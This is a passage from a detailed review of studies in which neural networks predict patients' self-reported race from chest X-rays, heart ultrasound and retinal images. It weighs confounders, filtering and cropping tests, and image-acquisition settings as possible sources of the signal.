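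They also considered whether discrimination and hardship wear down the body in ways a network could detect. Such damage should build up over a lifetime and make race easier to predict in older patients. The preprint gives AUCs for Black patients of 0.95 up to age 20, 0.91 from 20 to 40, 0.94 from 40 to 60, 0.95 from 60 to 80 and 0.93 over 80. The lack of a trend counts against slow accumulation, although the youngest group had only 43 Black test cases. Effects of childhood conditions would be present at every age, so the lack of a trend doesn't count against them.

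Finally, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on images from a single make of equipment and from a single hospital site. They report that prediction stayed strong in both cases, for chest X-rays and mammograms. Predicting race therefore does not require differences between machines or hospitals.

### Two results that fit less well

In one experiment that has attracted little attention, the team trained a network on MIMIC-CXR images with diseases distributed equally across the racial groups. The AUC for Black patients was only 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.95, less than half of what the networks achieved on the full collection. The article lists the experiment but does not discuss the result in its main text, and the preprint did not list it.

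Taken at face value, this result suggests that differences in disease supply much of the signal. That is hard to reconcile with the AUC of about 0.95 among Black patients with no finding, for whom disease could provide little signal. Alternatively, equalising the diseases may have forced the team to discard most of the images, leaving too few to train the network. But the preprint reports AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for a network trained on only 820 underweight cases, so a small training set would not obviously have this effect.

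The study did not train a race network on a random sample as small as the balanced one, a control like the one Gerrits and colleagues used for their retinal networks. That control could have shown whether the smaller sample explained the 0.75. Without it, the 0.75 remains the study's strongest hint that disease, or something that goes with it, matters more than the other tests suggest.

The network also did worse on CheXphoto, a collection of photographs of CheXpert X-rays, though still better than guessing. This drop is easier to explain, because photographing an X-ray alters its greys and blurs fine detail, which would weaken both an anatomical signal and a trace of the original equipment. The result shows that the signal is fragile in at least some conditions, but not where it comes from.

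### What the tests can exclude

Gichoya and colleagues claim in their abstract to show that race detection is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". The evidence supports the more careful position in their discussion, where they allow that several features together could be partly responsible and say only that they could not identify any that explained the result.

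The recorded traits cannot explain the network's result in any simple way. Squared distances are the fair comparison because they add up across independent features. The squared distance is about 0.30 for age, sex, disease and build together, and about 8.4 for the chest X-ray. By this measure, the recorded traits account for less than 4% of the separation the network achieved.

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) describe a network that predicted from MIMIC-CXR images whether a patient had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. The patient's age alone also gave 0.70, so age is a proxy that could explain the network's whole performance. For race, the comparable AUCs are 0.98 from images and 0.65 from proxies, and most of that gap is still unexplained.

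However, recorded traits are poor substitutes for what an X-ray shows. Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, does not distinguish fat from muscle, or a long trunk with short legs from a short trunk with long legs. Two people with the same body mass index can look quite different on a chest X-ray, which shows the width of the shoulders, the shape of the ribcage and where the fat lies.

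A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let S be some aspect of body shape that separates the groups by a distance d_S. Let r be its correlation with body mass index within each group, and suppose that body mass index differs between the groups only because S does. Then

d_BMI = r · d_S.

The observed distance for body mass index is 0.18, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.55. If r were 0.25, the distance for body shape would be about 0.71, and the AUC would be 0.69. Body shape could therefore be a far better clue than the body mass index test suggests, though by itself it would still fall well short of an AUC of 0.98.

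Breast images give a real example of how much a single recorded category can leave out. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* used many measurements computed from breast MRI scans, such as volumes, to predict whether women were Black or White. The accuracy was 60% to 70% with equal numbers in each group, equivalent to an AUC of roughly 0.64 to 0.77. A four-level density category had given an AUC of only 0.54. The comparison is loose because the scans and patients were different and the MRI measurements may also reflect scanner settings.

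Testing one factor at a time can also miss an explanation that is spread across many factors. Suppose the network used 28 independent features, each separating the groups by 0.54 standard deviations. Together they would give a distance of about 2.9 and an AUC of 0.980. Removing one feature completely would lower the AUC only to 0.978. The researchers could test all 28 this way and conclude that none mattered, even though together they were the whole explanation.

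The same reasoning applies to stratifying, which means testing within groups of similar people. An AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 within weight groups shows that the network does not depend on telling heavy people from light ones. It does not show that weight contributes nothing, or rule out any aspect of body shape that varies among people of the same weight. The combined test, which had an AUC of 0.65, better addresses the problem of many weak factors, but it covers only factors that had been recorded.

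### Hospitals, machines and missing labels

All three chest X-ray collections come from American university hospitals, so external validation cannot rule out practices these hospitals share, such as using the AP view for sicker patients. Gichoya and colleagues argue that everyone in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". They did not test this, and Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai that imaging can differ between units of one hospital.

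Training on a single make of equipment removes differences between manufacturers, but not differences in exposure, positioning or view. Later researchers concentrated on these remaining differences. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the view is a major contributor to race prediction. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a network confidently assigned to White patients with those it confidently assigned to Asian patients, and found mainly differences in procedure and context.

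The choice of patients could also distort the result. In *Reading Race*, a commentary on the preprint in the *London Review of Books*, Taylor called the work exceptionally careful but noted that results this good are often a sign of a flaw. Taylor suggested that university hospitals might have an unusual mix of patients, or that patients with a recorded race might be atypical. Missing race labels are unlikely to explain the high AUCs. Only 7.5% of Emory's patients lacked a recorded race, a far smaller share than in CheXpert, yet the networks did at least as well on Emory's Black and White patients as on CheXpert's. An unusual mix of patients is harder to rule out because no community hospital took part.

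### A weaker result in Michigan

Two years before the *Lancet Digital Health* article, Jabbour and colleagues tried to predict race from chest X-rays and largely failed. They studied 1,296 patients at a Michigan hospital who had developed acute respiratory failure, 9% of whom were Black. The network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Age alone gave an AUC of 0.61 in the same patients, so the team suspected that the network was mostly picking up a correlation between race and other traits.

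Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method was to blame. The Michigan network had first learned to recognise disease in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They say the researchers then adjusted only its final layers, which might have left it poorly suited to the new task. The Michigan paper describes such a method for diagnosing heart failure. For predicting race, it reports that training started from the earlier network but doesn't say that most of the layers stayed fixed.

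The small size of the dataset is a more likely cause. About 830 patients were available for training, of whom some 75 would have been Black, and the test set would have included only about 23 Black patients. The same team's results for age support this explanation. Their models distinguished older from younger patients with an AUC of 0.95 in CheXpert and 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR, but only 0.72 in Michigan, even though chest X-rays contain a lot of information about age.

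Illness may have made the task harder too. Patients in respiratory failure often have cloudy lungs, and tubes and wires can hide parts of the chest. The researchers also evened out the spread of greys in every image, which would weaken any clue in the overall brightness. How much each factor contributed is unclear, especially given the preprint's high AUCs from 820 underweight cases.

Sex, pacemakers and obesity remained easy to predict in Michigan, with AUCs of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.91. Breasts, pacemakers and body fat appear as large features that a network can learn from a few hundred examples. A signal made up of many faint features would take more examples to learn, so the Michigan result for race is compatible with the much higher figures from large collections. The obesity result also confirms that a network can detect build from the image, whether or not body mass index was recorded.

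### Race in heart ultrasound

The most direct challenge came from ultrasound videos of the heart rather than X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) used videos from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. A network trained on 99,909 Stanford videos predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, the AUCs at Stanford were 0.74 for Black, 0.73 for Asian and 0.71 for White patients. At Cedars-Sinai they fell to 0.71, 0.66 and 0.63.

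The researchers then asked whether other traits could explain these modest figures. At Cedars-Sinai, high blood pressure was more common in Black patients than in White patients (71% against 60%), as was chronic kidney disease (41% against 25%). A formula that used 17 such conditions, together with age and sex, separated White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62. A network trained on video of one standard view of the heart at Cedars-Sinai reached 0.59, so the medical records predicted race at least as well as the video did.

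That comparison favours the confounders, because the network did better when it combined four views. Its AUC for White patients rose to 0.71, a distance of 0.78, compared with 0.43 for the records. Known illnesses may explain much of the prediction from ultrasound, but the four-view result suggests that something else may also contribute.

In a second experiment, Duffy and colleagues made sex a clue to race by varying the mix of patients while keeping the number of training videos constant. With a bias of 80%, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the non-White patients were women. As the bias approached 100%, the AUC for race rose to 0.84, the same as the network's AUC for predicting sex. When they used age instead of sex as the clue, the AUC for race rose to 0.85. When they made race a clue to sex or age, the AUCs for sex and age barely changed, which suggests that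 the videos contained little information about race.

The experiment shows that a network asked for race will report sex if sex gives the answer. The rise in AUC also requires test patients with a similar skew, since predicting sex gains nothing where sex and race are unrelated. How much this matters in ordinary data depends on how far the groups really differ. If a network could read sex perfectly and used nothing else, its AUC for telling two racial groups apart would be

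AUC = ½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two groups. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, which gives an AUC of only 0.52. Balancing the sexes in the training data accordingly lowered the network's AUC for White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57.

Sex is a better clue to race in the chest X-rays. In the MIMIC-CXR training data that Banerjee and colleagues describe, men account for 57% of the White cases and 42% of the Black cases, so knowing each patient's sex would predict race with an AUC of 0.57. But when they trained and tested on one sex at a time, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.92 in men and 0.95 in women. Duffy and colleagues demonstrated a real mechanism, but it cannot produce AUCs this high.

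The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Duffy and colleagues showed that confounders can drive a prediction of race and can nearly explain a weak one. The chest X-ray team's prediction was much stronger, and the recorded confounders fell far short of explaining it. The images also contain different information. An ultrasound video shows a wedge of tissue around the heart, and Duffy and colleagues removed everything outside the wedge and shrank each frame to 112 by 112 pixels. A chest X-ray shows the ribs, shoulders, breasts and soft tissue, and more signs of how staff positioned the patient.

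Lee (2025), in *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans*, reports a network that distinguished Black from White patients with up to 96% accuracy from images of the heart, so the heart itself may not be what limits the prediction of race. Duffy and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other kinds of medical image.

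## What survives filtering, blurring and cropping

Researchers can only compare a network's predictions with traits that someone has recorded, so Gichoya and colleagues also looked for where in the image the information about race lies. They removed or degraded part of each chest X-ray and tested whether a network could still predict race. The AUC fell sharply only when very little of the image was left. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the information involves every region of the image and every level of detail, but a single simple feature that leaves traces everywhere could produce the same results.

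### Waves and filters

Adding together enough striped patterns can reproduce any greyscale image. Each pattern is a wave whose brightness rises and falls smoothly in one direction. Broad stripes supply the large shapes, such as the pale heart between two dark lungs, and narrow stripes supply sharp edges and fine texture. The two-dimensional Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave has to be and where its bright stripes fall. For an image of N by N pixels with brightness f(x, y), it computes

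F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/N),

where the sum runs over all the pixels. The whole numbers u and v count how many times the wave repeats across the image and down it. Each F(u, v), called a coefficient, is a complex number, whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives the position of the stripes. There are as many coefficients as pixels, and the inverse transform turns them back into the original image.

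Researchers usually arrange the coefficients in a square with F(0, 0), which represents the average brightness, at the centre. Broad waves lie near the centre and narrow ones near the edges. A filter sets some of the coefficients to zero before the inverse transform. A low-pass filter keeps only a disc in the centre, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter removes that disc, which leaves faint outlines on an even grey. A band-pass filter keeps only a ring, and a notch filter removes one.

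For an image N pixels wide, a disc of diameter D holds about πD²/(4N²) of the coefficients. The networks in the filter tests took images 224 pixels wide, so a disc with D = 10 holds 0.16% of the coefficients (about 79 out of 50,176) and one with D = 100 holds 15.7%. The preprint's appendix defines D as the diameter, but a figure caption calls it the radius. If the caption is right, the shares are four times as large, at 0.6% and 63%.

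If D is the diameter and the X-ray is about 40 centimetres wide, the waves inside the smaller disc have bright stripes at least 4 centimetres wide, and the waves outside the larger disc have bright stripes less than 4 millimetres wide.

### Race in filtered X-rays

Banerjee and colleagues trained a new network on each filtered version of the MIMIC-CXR images. With low-pass filters, the AUC stayed high until D fell to about 10, when the images were visibly very blurred. With high-pass filters, it stayed high until D rose to about 100, although the images looked blank well before that. The radiologists on the team could not tell that the most heavily filtered of these were X-rays.

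The high-pass result is less surprising given that a filter with D = 100 still keeps 84% of the coefficients if D is a diameter, or 37% if it is a radius. The filtered image looks blank because fine detail in an X-ray has low contrast, and people miss small differences in grey. A network can amplify those differences. The image still contains the edges of the ribs, heart and skin and some of the texture of bone. It may also contain detector noise, the effects of sharpening by the manufacturer's software and traces of file compression. Both anatomy and acquisition produce fine detail, so the test cannot separate their effects.

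The band-pass and notch results, which the preprint gives for White patients against all others, show how little any one level of detail matters.

| Ring (inner and outer D) | Share of coefficients | AUC with only this ring | AUC with this ring removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 0.8% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25 to 50 | 2.9% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 to 75 | 4.9% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75 to 100 | 6.8% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
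| 100 to 125 | 8.8% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125 to 150 | 10.8% | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Nearly every ring is enough on its own to predict race fairly well, and no single ring is necessary. Either the rings contain many separate clues to race, or they repeat the same one. Adding the squared distances for the six rings gives a rough test. Under the normal model, they sum to about 12.2, which would give an AUC of 0.993 if each ring held separate information. A network trained on all six rings together reached only 0.91, a squared distance of 3.6. Unless that network combined the rings very badly, most of the information in one ring is also in the others.

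Suppose the only difference between two groups was the width of the ribcage. A low-pass image would show a wider or narrower blur, and a high-pass image would show two faint lines, farther apart or closer together. The frequency rings in between would show the same width in stripes of other sizes, because a sharp edge contains waves of nearly every frequency. Removing one ring would leave the width visible in the rest. A researcher who ran the filter tests on this one feature could easily conclude that the information was spread across the whole spectrum.

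### Small, noisy and blurred images

Banerjee and colleagues also trained networks on MIMIC-CXR images shrunk to various sizes. The table gives the AUC for Black patients.

| Width in pixels | AUC |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.98 |
| 320 | 0.97 |
| 160 | 0.96 |
| 80 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.63 |

Each pixel in a 4 by 4 image is the average grey of a square about 10 centimetres wide in the original. The AUC of 0.63 is close to the 0.65 that the team got from age, sex, disease and build together in the Emory data. The 16 averages can reflect a patient's build, but they also depend on the exposure and the view. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* notes that other researchers have predicted race from counts of grey levels alone, so even the position of the greys may not be essential.

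The filter and resolution tests used networks retrained on the degraded images. A high AUC in such a test shows that those images still contain predictive information, but not that the original network, trained on ordinary X-rays, used the same information.

A low AUC after retraining also does not show that the information has gone. Shrinking an image to a width of M pixels removes waves that repeat more than M/2 times across it, much like a low-pass filter with D = M. An image 24 pixels wide should therefore contain almost everything in the ring from 10 to 25, as well as the broader waves inside it. Yet the network trained on 24-pixel images had an AUC of 0.76 for White patients, compared with 0.86 for the ring alone. One explanation is that the network in the resolution test, ResNet34, was unsuited to tiny images. It reduces the width of its input by a factor of 32, so a 24-pixel image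 reaches the final layers as a single point unless it is enlarged first. The other explanation is that D was a radius rather than a diameter. The ring would then include detail as fine as that in a 50-pixel image, and the two tests would agree.

For the noise and blur tests, the team trained the network on normal images and altered only the test images. They added random noise with a variance of 0.1, which typically changes a pixel by about a third of the full range if brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual. In the article by Gichoya and colleagues, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 with noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blur. A table in the preprint gives lower figures, 0.64 to 0.72 for noise and 0.59 to 0.64 for blur, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

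Performance in this kind of test may drop because the change destroys information, or because it makes the image so unlike the training data that the network misreads what remains. The second cause probably contributed to the blur result, because blurring is a form of low-pass filtering, and networks retrained on images only 40 pixels wide still reached an AUC of about 0.84. The original network reached only 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred images. The preprint doesn't give the strength of the blur, but unless it was very strong, the original network depended on fine detail that a retrained network can do without. This comparison comes closest to showing what the original network used.

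### The image in parts

To find out whether the information lay in one area, the team divided each X-ray into nine equal rectangles. They trained networks with one rectangle blacked out, and others on a single rectangle enlarged to the size of the full image. Blacking out any one of the nine left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. The single rectangles gave these results:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
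|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Radiographers' markers, which usually sit near a corner of the image, had helped Zech and colleagues' network recognise hospitals. Removing any corner made almost no difference to race prediction, and the left and right sides scored the same to two decimal places. This is good evidence against one kind of shortcut, since a marker on one side of the image cannot be the main source of the prediction.

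Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as the whole. That fairly describes only the top row. Under the normal model, the whole image's AUC of 0.91 corresponds to a distance of 1.9 standard deviations between the groups, compared with about 1.6 for the top row and 1.25 for the middle row. The decline from top to bottom may be a clue, because the top row normally shows the shoulders, collarbones and upper ribs, while the bottom centre shows mostly the spine and upper abdomen, where the image is pale and has little contrast.

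The nine rectangles also contain overlapping information. If their clues were independent, combining them would give an AUC above 0.99. Body build could cause this overlap, since a layer of fat affects the greys across much of the chest. An acquisition confound could too, since a change to the exposure or the contrast window alters every rectangle at once. Cropping would not remove such a change, so the patch test can't rule it out, though it can rule out a mark in one place.

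In the remaining localisation tests, the researchers altered only the test images. They used an automatic method to outline the lungs in 2,713 X-rays and discarded the poor outlines by hand. They then blacked out either the lungs or everything else.

| Test image | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lungs blacked out | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Only the lungs left | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

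The network evidently did not need the inside of the lungs, where doctors look for many of the diseases in question. But neither version removes the shape of the lungs, because the edge of the black area traces their outline. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* warns that a network can use the edges of a mask as a new shortcut. This is one reason its researchers also tried cropping disease models' images to a rectangle around the lungs. The figures for the lungs alone may also be low partly because the network was trained on whole X-rays, which look different from these images.

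Five radiologists looked at heatmaps of the network's predictions and found no structure that the heatmaps consistently highlighted. The team then covered each highlighted area with the smallest rectangle that would hide it. The network still had an AUC of at least 0.67 according to the article, while the preprint's table gives 0.79 to 0.88. On chest CT scans, slices from the top, middle and bottom of the chest were about equally useful. These results could mean that the same information is repeated in many places, or that there are many weak, separate clues.

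### Outlines and distortions

Some members of the same team thought lung shape was an important part of the answer. In the conference poster *Eliminating race-related AI shortcuts from chest radiography analysis*, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of simplifying X-rays. A Sobel filter, which keeps only places where brightness changes sharply, barely reduced the AUC for Black patients, from 0.956 to 0.940. Turning each image into a black-and-white silhouette reduced it to 0.829, and smoothing the silhouette's outline reduced it further, to 0.790. Cropping progressively closer to the centre reduced it to 0.929, 0.858 and then 0.764.

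From these figures Wang and colleagues concluded that the outline of the lungs is crucial and that pixel intensity does not matter. The first conclusion is plausible but not established. A Sobel filter keeps the edges of ribs, breasts and shoulders as well as lungs, and cropping removes the shoulders and soft tissue along with the outer edge of the lungs. The second conclusion does not fit the silhouette result, in which removing the greys reduced the squared distance between the groups by more than two thirds, from 5.8 to 1.8. Even the silhouettes depend partly on brightness, because the method sets its cut-off between black and white from the greys in each image.

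A later study by the group, *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024), distorted the geometry of X-rays but left most of their grey levels unchanged. The researchers rotated the images by up to 90 degrees in either direction, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and bent them as a fisheye lens would. They trained and tested networks on these distorted images.

| Predicted trait | AUC, ordinary images | AUC, distorted images |
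|---|---|---|
| Race: Asian | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| Race: Black | 0.954 | 0.826 |
| Race: White | 0.950 | 0.821 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 |

Sex remained easy to predict, probably because a breast shadow is recognisable at any angle or size. Race became much harder to predict, which suggests a network normally depends on the position, size or proportions of something in the chest. Shrinking the images also removed fine detail, but the resolution tests suggest this would have reduced performance less. Rotation destroys very little information apart from the corners, and given the angle, a network could turn the image back. Yet the poster reports that heavy rotation alone lowered the AUC for Black patients from 0.954 to 0.825. Much of the drop therefore came from race becoming harder to learn, even though most of the information was still there.

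These results also weaken Gichoya and colleagues' conclusion that technical attempts to remove racial information were unlikely to succeed. They argued this because only extreme degradation had reduced the prediction of race, and such images would be useless for diagnosis. In the 2024 study, distorting the images lowered the average AUC for detecting abnormalities only from 0.744 to 0.724. The same distortions weakened the prediction of race far more, though they did not eliminate it.

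### Race from tracings of infants' retinal vessels

The probable source of the racial information is much simpler in an example from eye research. The back of the eye tends to be darker in Black people than in White people, and a colour photograph shows this. Developers of diagnostic software have therefore sometimes replaced the photograph with a tracing of its blood vessels, assuming that this removes pigment. Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Not Color Blind*, using 4,095 photographs of 245 premature infants, 94 of them Black and 151 White according to their parents. All had been screened for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease in which the retinal vessels grow abnormally, but the researchers included only infants whose vessels looked normal.

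The tracings came from a U-Net, a type of neural network, which estimated the probability that each pixel belonged to a main artery or vein. Lighter greys show higher probabilities. The researchers removed pixels whose probability fell below various thresholds. They also made two-tone versions, with every remaining pixel white, and thinned versions, with every vessel reduced to a line one pixel wide. For each version, they trained a new network to predict race and tested it on photographs of 70 other infants. The table gives the AUC for single images. The AUC for the original colour photographs was 0.999.

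| Pixels kept | Grey map | Two-tone map | Thinned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.959 | 0.974 | 0.944 |
| Vessel probability 20% or more | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.872 |
| 59% or more | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.829 |
| 78% or more | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.795 |
| 90% or more | 0.679 | 0.654 | 0.639 |
| 98% or more | 0.528 | 0.515 | 0.522 |
| Only 4% or less | 0.905 | 0.970 | 0.949 |

The maps in the last row contain only pixels that the U-Net had scored as almost certainly not main vessels, and the grey versions look black to a person. When the researchers turned the faint pixels white, race could be predicted as well from these maps as from the complete two-tone map. Much of the information about race was therefore in the background, not in the vessels the map was meant to show.

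Coyner and colleagues think that the U-Net is the most likely source. It was trained to trace vessels on images from a set of infants who were 93% White. On a darker retina, it may be less able to follow a vessel to the edge of the picture or to tell retinal vessels from those of the choroid behind them. The maps of White infants did contain more traced pixels on average. A vessel map without colour can therefore still reflect differences in brightness in the original photograph.

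The researchers hesitated because the U-Net had been trained on grey images with adjusted contrast, not on colour images. That is not a strong objection, because removing colour leaves differences in brightness, and adjusting the contrast may not make a vessel stand out equally well against dark and pale backgrounds.

The vessels themselves may also differ. Coyner and colleagues cite a study that found wider retinal arteries and veins in Black adults than in White adults, after accounting for age, sex and the place of imaging. Width cannot be the whole explanation, since the thinned maps still gave an AUC of 0.944, and 0.795 when limited to confidently traced vessels. Branching patterns could also differ, but so could the number of vessels the U-Net traced. To separate these explanations, researchers would need vessel maps from a method that works equally well on dark and pale retinas.

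A second member of the team repeated part of the work, splitting the infants differently and changing the training settings, and got an AUC of 0.97 from the grey maps. This makes a programming error unlikely, though most of the infants were the same. The journal version, *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2023), concludes that racial information can be very hard to remove from fundus photographs.

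The results for the infants' maps resembled those for chest X-rays. Models could still predict race from images that looked empty, and the AUC declined gradually as the researchers removed more of each image. Yet the signal in the retina probably comes from ordinary pigment, whose effects the tracing software had spread through the map. A signal that survives severe degradation can therefore have a simple cause, and in chest X-rays that cause could be a feature of the body or a machine setting.

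## Image acquisition as the explanation, 2023 to 2025

A machine setting that lightens or darkens a whole X-ray also changes how many pixels have each shade of grey. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether these counts alone are enough to predict race. They used 298,827 frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and from university hospitals in Indianapolis, Atlanta and Minneapolis.

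### Race from counts of grey

The researchers stored each image in 256 shades, numbered from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and calculated the percentage of pixels with each shade:

h_k = 100 · n_k / N,

where n_k is the number of pixels with shade k and N is the number of pixels in the image. They left out shade 0, which often comes from later processing, such as rotating the image. Each X-ray became a list of 255 numbers. Shuffling the pixels at random would turn the picture into noise without changing any of these numbers, so a model that receives only the list cannot use the position of the ribs or the outline of the lungs.

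They trained two kinds of model on the lists, a small neural network and boosted trees. Boosted trees add together many simple decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives the AUCs.

| Images | Black or White, network | Black or White, trees | Black or any other, network | Black or any other, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
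| The other hospitals together | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Everything | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The trees' AUC of 0.77, which the abstract gives as the best result, may be an error. The results table lists it beside an accuracy of 68.5%, but about three quarters of the images belong to patients who are not Black, so labelling every image "not Black" would be more accurate. The small network had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684 on the same task. If the trees' two figures were swapped, their AUC was 0.685.

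Even the lower figures for the pooled images probably overstate how much the greys reveal about race. Both models scored higher on the pooled images than on either part alone, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did when they pooled images from two hospitals. About 55% of the Black patients' images and 27% of the White patients' came from outside MIMIC-CXR. A program that recognised only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would therefore separate the two groups with an AUC of ½ + (0.55 − 0.27)/2, or 0.64.

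Grey counts could easily reveal which collection an image came from. The MIMIC-CXR images were already in 256 shades, while the team converted the others by dividing every pixel by the brightest value in the image. One very bright object, such as a metal marker, therefore changes all the counts. The results from separate collections are a better guide to race itself. They were mostly between 0.58 and 0.70, with a high of 0.74 in Minneapolis.

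### How a body and a machine change the same greys

A beam of X-rays weakens exponentially as it passes through tissue:

I = I₀ · e^(−Σ μᵢtᵢ),

where I₀ is the strength of the beam, tᵢ is the thickness of each tissue in its path and μᵢ is how strongly that tissue absorbs X-rays. The machine's software takes the logarithm and converts it to a shade of grey. In simplified form,

g = c + w(Σ μᵢtᵢ − ln I₀),

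where a higher g is paler, w sets the contrast and c sets the overall brightness.

An even layer of fat raises the grey value g by the same amount everywhere in the chest. A weaker beam or a higher offset c does too, so one cannot tell from the grey values alone whether the patient or the machine made the image paler. Bone density is in principle easier to separate from the machine's effects, because denser bone lightens only the pixels behind bone. But a higher tube voltage produces more penetrating X-rays and reduces the contrast between bone and soft tissue, which can make dense bone look less dense.

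Radiographers or automatic controls also increase the exposure for thick chests, which need more radiation. If researchers compare only images with similar exposures, they remove some of the differences in build along with the differences in technique.

Burns and colleagues found that Black patients' images had more pixels between shades 10 and 65 and fewer between 170 and 190. In a sample X-ray, the lower range covered background, skin, muscle and some of the lung, and the higher range covered bone and some organs. This is not the pattern one would most simply expect from denser bone, although the densest bone could have shifted into shades paler than 190. The researchers caution that a shade does not correspond to one tissue, because structures overlap in a chest X-ray. They also accept that the pixel counts still contain information about body build.

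### One machine with fixed settings

To reduce the influence of equipment, the team selected about 72,000 Emory images from one model of machine, the Carestream DRX-Revolution. They then limited these to a narrow range of tube voltage, exposure or both. For comparison, they trained an ordinary image network on the full X-rays. The table gives the AUC for separating Black from White patients.

| Held constant on this machine | Grey counts, small network | Full image |
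|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Tube voltage | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Exposure | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Voltage and exposure | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Voltage, exposure, sex, age group and inpatient status | 0.69 | none given |

The AUC for the grey counts rose after the team removed differences in voltage. It should have fallen if the networks had been predicting race from those differences. The size of the rise means little, because the team trained each small network only once and the controlled sets were smaller. One network, trained to distinguish Black patients from all others with both settings fixed, reached an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing and suggests that its training failed.

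The results for full images are much more consistent. None of these controls lowered the AUC from 0.99. The DRX-Revolution is a mobile bedside machine, so most of its images were probably AP views, and a mixture of AP and PA views is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.99.

Body mass index had a small effect at most. For patients in a single weight group, the AUC from grey counts was 0.62 to 0.65 with the small network, compared with 0.65 for all the Emory images, and 0.65 to 0.67 with trees, compared with 0.70.

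Grey counts supply roughly 5% of the separation between groups that a network achieves from the full image. Under the normal model, the counts' AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.5 between the groups, and the network's AUC of 0.99 to about 10.8. Even with the machine, voltage and exposure fixed, the patient's posture, the distance to the tube, the edges of the field and the software's processing can still vary.

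### View, contrast window and field of view

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, examined some of these remaining differences in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert: the contrast window, the field of view (how much of the body the image includes) and the view position. The study found that these parameters influence networks trained to predict race, and that part of the effect reflects differences between racial groups in the original hospital data. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites this work in describing view position as a major contributor, and excludes side views for that reason.

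An acquisition parameter can influence a prediction without explaining much of its accuracy. Suppose that 60% of White patients' images and 50% of Black patients' images were AP views. A well-trained network would then score an AP image as slightly more likely to come from a White patient, by ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, in log-odds. Changing the view would therefore shift the network's score every time. But the view alone would predict race with an AUC of only 0.55. For it to reach 0.98, the shares of AP views in the two groups would have to differ by 96 percentage points.

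Gichoya and colleagues had assumed that hospitals take X-rays independently of race, which has not always been true. *Equity, diversity, and inclusion*, a review of disparities in radiology, recounts that until 1968, X-ray technicians routinely gave Black patients higher doses of radiation because of unfounded assumptions about their bodies. This practice can't have affected MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert, whose images date from this century, but it shows that race can affect a machine's settings directly, as well as through illness or the choice of hospital.

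The contrast window is the least likely of Lotter's three parameters to supply most of the signal. Wang and colleagues applied histogram equalisation to every image before training their networks. This reassigns the greys so that each shade covers about the same number of pixels. It uses only the order of the pixels from dark to pale, so it cancels any change in brightness or contrast that preserves that order. It also removes most of the information in Burns and colleagues' pixel counts. The networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.954. Equalisation cannot restore detail that a narrow window has already turned solid black or white, so the window could still have a smaller effect.

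Field of view may matter a little more. The preprocessing study measured how strongly disease-detecting networks encode race. Evening out the contrast within small tiles of each image made almost no difference. Cropping each image to a rectangle around the lungs, which makes the field of view more uniform, lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 in CheXpert but left it almost unchanged in MIMIC-CXR (0.641 against 0.639). The drop could also come from the anatomy that cropping removes. A network trained to detect disease may also discard much of the image's information about race.

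### A separate threshold for each view

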